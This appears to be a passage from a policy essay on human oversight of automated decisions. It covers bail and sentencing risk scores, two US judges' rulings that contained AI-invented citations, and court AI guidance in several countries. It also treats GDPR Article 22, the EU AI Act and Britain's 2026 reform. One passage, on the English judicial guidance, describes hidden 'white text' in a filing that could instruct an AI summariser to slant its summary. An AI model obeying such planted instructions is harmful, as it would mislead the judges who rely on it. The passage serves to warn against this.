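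Judges' departures from risk scores are harder to defend when they differ by race. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kentucky judges ignored leniency recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so the reform widened the racial gap in pretrial release. Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Elsewhere, human discretion corrected bias in the algorithm. The RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) concludes that if the judges who seldom follow the recommendations did so more often, more people could be released before trial and racial gaps would shrink, with no effect on public safety.

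No general rule that judges should follow or resist risk scores fits all these findings. A court would have to know whether its tool recommends harsher treatment than its judges would choose, and for which defendants its judges make exceptions. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommend clear procedures for overrides and monitoring of their effects. Monitoring could reveal patterns that no single appeal would, such as a judge making exceptions only for white defendants.

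### Virginia's law on AI tools

In 2025 Virginia made human decision-making a legal requirement in bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and prison supervision. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), the judicial officer or other person in charge must make each decision, and none may occur "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law's definition of a tool includes any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and produces predictions or recommendations, so it covers simple point scores as well as newer AI.

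Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, said it aimed to prevent "over-reliance" on such tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The enacted section does little to prevent it. The version that first passed the House of Delegates would have barred a tool's output from being the "sole basis" for a decision, according to VPAP's *HB1642* (2025), but the enacted section leaves those words out. A judge who adopts every recommendation after a glance still formally makes the decision.

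The section does not specify what the person must know about the tool or how long they must spend on a case, and it contains no penalty. Defendants may challenge a recommendation through "any challenge or objection permitted by law", which preserves existing rights without adding a right to see the formula. The law would stop a prison from letting software deny parole by itself, but it would have changed nothing for Loomis, whose judge was fully involved. Wisconsin's court-made rules are stricter because they require reasons independent of the score.

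### Who answers for a bad decision

A defendant who thinks a score led to an unlawful sentence can appeal, and the usual remedy is a new hearing. US judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts unless they act in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. The immunity is meant to let judges decide cases without fearing a lawsuit from the loser, and it would also protect a judge who misused a risk score.

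Judges still face discipline for misconduct, and in many states they face voters, so the blame that Albright thinks they want to avoid must be mostly public rather than legal. The public blames judges more for releasing the wrong person than for jailing the wrong person. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is a victim and there may be news coverage, but if a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. Unlike the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, judges have real power over the outcome, and when they use it too harshly, the defendant suffers nearly all the harm.

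Suing a tool's makers is also difficult. A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation that had funded the PSA. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the PSA was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. The ruling concerned one state's statute and a tool that was not sold commercially. A vendor like Northpointe might be more vulnerable to such a claim, but a criminal defendant who sued would first have to show that the formula was defective, and the formula is secret.

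Since 2019, Idaho law has required the builders of pretrial risk tools to make their data and validation records public, and has barred them from using trade secrecy to block a criminal defendant's request for evidence. If a similar law had applied to sentencing tools, Loomis could have found out how much his twelve arrests had added to his score.

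## Judges who use generative AI

A risk score is one item in a judge's file, and the judge still has to write the decision. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text on request, can also find precedents, summarise the evidence and draft the decision. The judge is then the only required human check, because nobody else has to approve a judgment before it takes effect. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material, and in October 2026 an appeals court took one of the cases away from its judge.

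### The two withdrawn rulings

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors in the opinion. Senator Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out those errors in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). The opinion quoted two statements by the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited. It also attributed quotes to earlier court decisions that do not contain them, and said that judges in some earlier cases had refused to dismiss claims that they had in fact dismissed.

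CorMedix was asking Neals to dismiss the lawsuit, and each misreported case made that request look weaker than it was. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after he got the letter. His replacement opinion, issued on August 19, denied the motion to dismiss.

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The order also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory", and stated without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes.

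The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate's court replaced the order with a corrected version backdated to July 20, removed the original from the public docket and refused to restore it, calling the inaccuracies "clerical". Wingate (2025) later explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. But courts grant temporary restraining orders to prevent imminent harm, so an unsupported claim that the harm has already begun is part of the legal reasoning.

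### How the errors passed review

Both judges explained themselves in letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which forwarded the letters to Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but only by word of mouth. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", which lists the parties.

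According to both accounts, chambers normally review every draft several times and check its citations, but an early draft was docketed before any review. The letters are dated one day apart and describe this in almost the same sentences, so they are hardly independent evidence. Neither explains who filed the draft or whether the judge had read it. Either Wingate read the order and failed to notice that 11 of the plaintiffs it listed were not parties to the case, or he did not read it and an order with legal force was issued in his name without his having decided what it should say.

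Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, to the final draft. The printing rule is the best of these changes because staff would discover an invented case when they tried to print it. It works no matter who used which tool, while a ban depends on interns obeying it. The printing rule would not catch an invented plaintiff, and it would catch a misreported outcome like those in the CorMedix opinion only if someone read the printout.

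### What the appeals court did

Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate's letter to the Administrative Office that October described his new checks but did not mention this citation. People who already knew that the order contained fabrications therefore left one in place, which reflects worse on human review than the original mistake does.

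On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued in August 2025 and sent the case to a different judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge had asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced nearly the same question about Eric Loomis's risk score and accepted the sentencing judge's word. Reassigning the case is more reliable, because nobody has to work out what influenced the first judge.

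The Fifth Circuit acted both because of the fabrications and because it thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark is sarcastic, but the difficulty it describes is real, because a person reading a bad argument in the order cannot tell whether a judge believed it or a program produced it and nobody objected.

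The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate. Both judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate" action over the conduct of the intern and the clerk, without specifying it. Lawyers have fared worse for similar mistakes. A court fined one lawyer $5,000 for a motion with eight citations to nonexistent cases, according to Grassley's letter. Because Wingate has judicial immunity and a lifetime post, his errors did him little harm. They mostly harmed the teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction. Those plaintiffs had several weeks to seek a rehearing, and the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after that deadline or after the court refused, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026).

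### What courts forbid

The federal courts sent interim guidance to all their judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals withdrew his opinion. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes its contents as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, urges "extreme caution" on novel legal questions, and recommends that users independently verify everything the software produces. Grassley called for firmer policies that are "decisive, meaningful and permanent", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

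Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Law360 that, as of June 2026, each of the 94 federal districts was still responsible for its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About one in three permitted AI in chambers, and one in four had no official policy. With so few replies, sampling error alone could move the first figure by about nine percentage points either way. That figure also measures permission, not use, and Neals would have counted as a judge who forbids AI.

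State courts have gone further in some respects. New York's interim policy of October 2025 binds judges as well as staff and limits them to approved tools (Law360, *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, 2025). California adopted a rule and a separate standard on generative AI, effective September 1, 2025 (Judicial Council of California, *Judicial Branch Administration*, 2025). Its model policy for courts covers everything staff do with generative AI, but covers judges only for tasks "outside of their adjudicative role" (Judicial Council of California, 2025). For the decisions themselves, California judges have only the standard, which is advisory, so the firmest rules apply to the least important uses. The likely reason for treating decisions differently is judicial independence, since a court administrator who could dictate how judges research a ruling might influence the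 ruling.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. They must always read the underlying documents and check the accuracy of AI output before relying on it. They may use AI to summarise long texts, but the guidance advises against using it for legal analysis or to find law they cannot verify independently, partly on the grounds that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment describes the chatbots of 2025 and is becoming less true with each new model. The duty to read the documents will last longer because it does not depend on AI performing poorly.

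The English guidance also warns about "white text", hidden wording in a document that a computer can read but a person cannot. A litigant could use it to instruct a program that summarises court filings to slant its summary. The filing would look ordinary to the judge, who could notice the slant only by reading the filing itself.

In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees, and included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the ruling. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because Padilla had consulted the program after reaching a reasoned decision. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

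Brazil's National Council of Justice, which regulates the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution lets judges use generative AI to help with drafting if they review the text and remain fully responsible for it. It also bans some systems, including those that predict crime from a person's characteristics.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that bars AI from ever deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and judges may stop using a tool at any time. But the opinion also encourages courts to develop software that warns when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. Such a warning gives a judge a reason to conform, much as Kentucky's bail recommendations protected judges from blame when they followed them.

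| Courts | Main limit on the judge | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2025 | Advice not to delegate decisions, and to verify all output | Judges should consider it | None in the guidance, and districts set their own policies |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Must read the documents and check AI output | No general duty | No stated penalty |
| Colombia, 2024 | AI may not replace the judge's reasoning | Judges must make clear where and how they used AI | Higher courts can overturn a ruling that breaches due process |
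| Brazil, 2025 | Must review AI drafts, and may not use banned systems | Optional in the judgment, but courts must log the use | Binding on courts, with monitoring and audits |
| China, 2022 | AI output is for reference only | Tools must come with an explanation of their functions and limits | Judges answer for the decision under existing rules |

All five systems require a human to decide, but none sets a minimum time for the decision. Neals's oral ban was stricter than any of these rules and still failed. Rules that leave evidence of checking, such as Brazil's logs or the printed cases in Wingate's chambers, are therefore more useful than rules about who decides.

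### The judge's own reasons

The case for using AI is strongest in the slowest courts. Brazil has roughly 80 million pending cases, or more than 4,000 for each judge. A claimant who waits years for a pension gets little comfort from knowing that a human will write every word of the decision. Much of a judgment is also routine. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that US federal judges are trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. People without lawyers might also benefit if a judge could use AI to quickly make sense of a confused filing or explain a ruling in plainer language.

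Checking the output of generative AI uses up some of the time it saves. If the software saves four hours on an opinion with 40 citations, and each citation takes five minutes to verify, the checks take three hours and 20 minutes and the net saving is 40 minutes. A clerk's draft also needs checking, but a clerk has usually opened the cases. The saving is larger for a procedural history, which a judge can compare with the docket in minutes, and smaller for legal argument.

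Consistency is a weaker argument for judges using generative AI than it looks. A tool that finds similar cases can help judges treat like cases alike, but a chatbot that drafts the decision may give two judges different answers because they worded the question differently. If every judge did get the same answer, they would all repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

However, judges have a duty to give their own reasons. Under Brazil's constitution, a judgment without reasons is void. Reasons let the losing side see whether the judge considered its arguments, and they let an appeals court check the judge's reasoning. An accurate AI draft could serve both purposes, but judges also test their decisions by writing out the reasons. A judge who tries to justify a conclusion sometimes finds that the argument fails and changes the result. Drafting with AI removes that test, because the software can write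 a fluent opinion for either side.

Law clerks have drafted opinions for generations, and few people think that makes the rulings illegitimate. A judge can adopt someone else's words if the judge understands the argument well enough to defend it without the draft. A judge can ask a clerk why a precedent is there and how sure they are of it. A chatbot will answer the same questions, but it may invent the answers as well as the precedent.

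When a judge uses AI therefore matters more than how much of the text it writes. Padilla had made up his mind before he consulted ChatGPT, so its answers could at most confirm his view. In the CorMedix case, the software helped with the research, so it could influence which precedents the judge saw. Like a commander with a target list from Maven, the judge could not easily tell what the software had left out. A sensible rule would let AI draft the background of a case, but require judges to record their conclusion and main reasons before asking it for legal argument. No court system in the table requires this.

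### Whether a party can find out

A litigant can rarely discover that a judge used AI unless the judge admits it. US courts generally do not let litigants question judges or their clerks about how they reached a decision. A judgment may contain clues, such as the unfamiliar citations and leftover prompts that the English guidance tells judges to look for in lawyers' filings. These clues reveal careless use, but a judgment that relies on a subtly wrong AI summary may contain no false citations.

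In both 2025 cases, the use of AI came to light only after the rulings were found to contain false quotations, which took checks by opposing lawyers, press reports and a senator's letter. Even then, the evidence nearly disappeared from public view. The Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later filing. Wingate argued that someone might rely on a flawed order if it stayed on the docket. That concern is fair, but a notice across the top of the order would have addressed it. Neals's replacement opinion did mention the withdrawn one, contrary to Grassley's complaint. Neals quoted a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote did not mention ChatGPT or the false quotations, so readers would learn that the first opinion had been withdrawn but not why.

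Requiring judges to disclose every use of AI would be hard to apply because the technology is now part of ordinary legal research. Both judges noted that even their citation-checking software contains it. If every judgment carried the same notice, it would be no more useful than the standard cautions on COMPAS scores. Colombia's version is better because it tells parties which passages came from a program, so they know what to check.

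Brazil's automatic log does not rely on judges to disclose their AI use, and auditors could use it to find out whether AI-assisted rulings are overturned on appeal more often than others. But the log belongs to the court, and a party who reads only the judgment may never learn what is in it. It also would not have recorded the CorMedix intern's use of a public chatbot, which the intern told nobody about.

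## European rights against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, generally bars companies and public agencies from letting software alone make an important decision about a person. The GDPR took effect in 2018. The rule stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision, so courts have had to decide what counts as a real part. Their rulings come closer to a legal test for whether human review is merely nominal than anything in the American rules on weapons or sentencing.

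The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems in courts, benefits offices and other sensitive settings, but the EU has postponed this requirement until at least December 2027. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 with looser rules in February 2026.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

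Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A right that people had to invoke would do little for those who never learn that software rejected them.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them. Germany's social code, for example, lets agencies issue fully automated benefit decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A decision based on sensitive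 data, such as health records, requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in it before it is made. Where software is allowed to decide alone, human review afterwards, on request, is a safeguard.

Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation. Each country decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies. These duties fall on the organisation, not on the employee who clicks "confirm", so the law does not make the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

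A separate 2016 EU directive covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts. It contains a similar ban, with an exception for decisions authorised by a law that also gives people a right to human intervention. The directive would probably do little for a European defendant in the position of Eric Loomis, whose judge in Wisconsin had seen a secret risk score. The judge also considered the crime and Loomis's history, so the decision was not solely automated.

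### When the human does not count

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output, with no actual influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. Much the same standard applies when a person requests a review of an automated decision, and the reviewer should also consider any new information the person provides. The guidelines include no method for measuring the quality of a review.

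In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's reviewers met a standard of this kind. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said two members of a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account, and a lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

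The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which is sensible because a driver cannot know what happened in the company's offices. The court therefore did not establish that the reviewers were careless. They may have studied each file closely and left no record that Uber could produce.

The court was right to give weight to the lack of a hearing. Reviewers who see only the software's evidence can repeat its mistake, as with the school in Minab. At a hearing, a driver might explain that an odd route was due to a closed road.

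The Amsterdam ruling most directly addresses power and information, two of the four things that Crootof and colleagues look for in a responsible human. It sets no minimum time for a review, but a company that has to prove its reviewers considered the evidence will struggle if its own records show they spent ten seconds on each case.

In a related case decided the same day, the court ordered Uber to give drivers information about some of its automated decisions. A Dutch court later ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with an order to disclose such information.

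### A credit score that counts as the decision

A lender can have an employee sign every loan refusal and still let a credit score determine the result. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

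The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, which software had plainly done by itself. As for the effect on the woman, the German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that a credit score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

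The court's main reason was that SCHUFA's reading of Article 22 would leave a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not bind SCHUFA, whose score had in effect determined the refusal. The woman could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice treated the step that largely determined the outcome as the decision, so a human signature later in the process does not necessarily take a case outside the rules on solely automated decisions. This approach is better than the one in Virginia's law on AI in criminal justice, which is satisfied if a human formally makes the final decision.

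The phrase "draws strongly" is still vague. A score that leads to refusal in 95 percent of cases presumably qualifies, but one that does so in 60 percent may not. The test also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which it cannot fully observe. One lender might treat a score as final while another uses the same score as a reason to ask for payslips.

In that case, one organisation produced the score and another made the decision. If a public agency runs its own scoring software, it is responsible for both steps, so the gap that worried the court does not arise. A court would then be more likely to ask whether the agency's reviewer had any real influence, as the Amsterdam judges did in the Uber case.

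### What counts as an explanation

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know why it went against them. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company (case C-203/22).

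An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The Austrian authorities found that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the order.

The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

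Suppose a company requires 70 points and gives an applicant 62. It might usefully explain that she lost 12 points for two late payments and would otherwise have passed. If she paid both bills on time, she would then know what to dispute without seeing the full formula. She would need to know more about the formula to argue that 12 points is too many for two late payments.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Loomis had no such procedure for testing the secret COMPAS formula.

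Article 15's duty to explain the logic is tied to solely automated decisions, so the person affected can lose the right to that explanation if an agency gives a human a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to learn what role a high-risk system played in a significant decision about them, even when an official made it.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

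Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems and mainly binds the companies that develop them. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
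- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

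Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally does not require a human in the loop. An employee who supervises a stream of automated decisions and can stop it may satisfy the article without approving any of them. The restriction on decisions by software alone comes from the GDPR, so the two laws have to be read together. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision.

The provision on automation bias is hard to enforce, since a developer cannot make an official stay sceptical, and an on-screen warning may do no more than the standard cautions on COMPAS reports. A developer could, however, hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded a provisional one. Article 14 does not require this, but an inspector could easily check for it.

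The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check helps only if the same problem, such as a blurred photograph, does not mislead both people.

EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exemption could remove the check where a false match would do the most harm.

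#### Courts and benefits

The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. According to the preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so the category fits a court's official research tool better than the public chatbot that Judge Neals's intern used.

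Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Human involvement can therefore help determine whether a system is permitted, so it is especially important that the involvement is real.

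Wrong decisions about benefits can ruin families, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, cut, withdraw or reclaim them. But its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A simple program that stops payments whenever two databases disagree could fall outside Article 14, even if it does serious harm. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

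#### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a police force later adopts the same software for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

One reason the preamble gives for the exclusion is that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. But the talks in Geneva have not produced a binding rule on human control. A European official who uses AI to cancel a housing allowance will therefore face more detailed oversight rules than an officer who uses a program like Maven to choose targets.

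### The delay and the proposed changes to Article 22

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include most of those in courts and benefits offices, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

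That is a fair reason for some delay, since developers can hardly design for "effective" oversight without knowing how it will be tested. But public bodies may have even longer, because the original Act gave them until August 2, 2030 to make existing systems comply, and the Commission's proposal for the delay kept that date, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*. An agency that already uses AI to assess claims might not have to meet Article 14 until then.

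In November 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal, also part of the EU's Digital Omnibus, to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two versions allow almost the same decisions, since "prohibited unless" and "permitted only if" are logically equivalent. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and a right gives individuals a basis for a legal claim.

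National governments have resisted that part of the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise that kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception. Under the compromise, a company could argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the current rule, a workable human alternative can be evidence that automation was unnecessary.

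This change would have strengthened Uber's position, according to a study for the European Trade Union Institute that Turki describes. The company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. Drivers could still have demanded human intervention afterwards, a safeguard that the Council of the EU (2026) retained in a draft from May. The change would mainly move human involvement from before the decision to after it, when the driver has already lost the income.

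The study also warns that workers may find it harder to get the evidence they need. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse data requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could include preparing an employment claim. The Council's May draft focuses instead on requests made with "abusive intention", a ground that should be harder to use against an ordinary worker. Drivers learned how Uber's systems affected them partly through data requests, so restricting them could weaken Article 22 without altering its wording.

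National governments agreed on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, but the European Parliament does not yet have one (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament should vote in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations can start only after that. Parliament's June draft largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). As of December 2026, the original Article 22 is still the law.

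### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already made the change that EU governments resisted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. The government set that date in regulations made a week earlier, on January 29, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that commentators criticised the short notice.

Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new law replaces a general prohibition with a more permissive approach based on safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. It no longer has to fit the decision into one of three exceptions. The old restrictions still largely apply to health records and other sensitive data.

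Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The article puts into statute roughly what the European guidelines already required but does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published draft guidance on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

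A minister can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulations could clarify the test, for instance by ruling out bulk approvals. A government short of caseworkers could also use them to weaken the test by accepting a very brief review.

### An officer who confirms 98 percent of refusals

Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, and an officer confirms 980 of the refusals and reverses 20. The 98 percent confirmation rate alone does not show whether the review was real. The officer may have caught every mistake if only 20 refusals were wrong, but missed at least 80 if 100 were wrong. The agency could check by having a second official decide a random sample of the 980 claims from scratch, without seeing the software's answer.

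A court would want to know how much time the officer has for each case and whether the officer can open the claimant's documents, contact the claimant and reverse a refusal without a manager's permission. An officer who handles 80 refusals in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which may be enough to check a date of birth but not a disputed medical history. The 20 reversals help the agency because they show that the officer has some power to disagree, though they help much less if all 20 corrected typing errors.

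In the EU, a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would require the agency to show that the review was meaningful. If an outside company had supplied a score, the claimant could also rely on the SCHUFA judgment, because a 98 percent confirmation rate looks a lot like refusal "in almost all cases".

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's review is meaningful | Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant relies on ordinary appeals | Articles 22A to 22D do not apply, and the claimant relies on ordinary appeals |
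| The review is nominal | Unlawful unless a law authorises automated refusals, because the contract exception does not fit and consent is doubtful | Generally lawful if the agency provides the four safeguards |
| The claim involves health data | Needs explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
| AI oversight duties | Article 14, from December 2027 or later, if the software counts as AI | No equivalent of Article 14 |

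Claimants' consent to automated decisions is doubtful because someone who needs the money can hardly say no. If no law authorised the automated refusals, the EU agency would have to decide the claims again.

The reform changes less for British benefits than the table suggests. Since 1998, social security law has allowed a computer to make many benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for its operation. The department that pays benefits could therefore already cite a law authorising automation.

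In the EU, an agency without such a law has a reason to keep the officer and present a nominal review as a real one. In Britain, it can openly remove the officer and offer a review to anyone who asks. The British arrangement is more honest, but it may correct fewer mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the officer could have caught at most 20 of them. Leaving aside ordinary appeals, which exist under both systems, review on request would match that only if at least 20 of the 100 wrongly refused claimants asked for a review and won.

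## Benefits systems that wrongly accused claimants

In the 2010s, benefits agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, took officials out of most debt decisions and left claimants to disprove the debts. Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often before any official had looked at the case. Dutch officials reviewed the families that a risk model picked out, but the model gave no reason for selecting them.

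### How Robodebt calculated a debt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit claimants declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. Before raising a debt, they read the file, contacted the claimant and, if questions remained, asked the employer for exact pay details.

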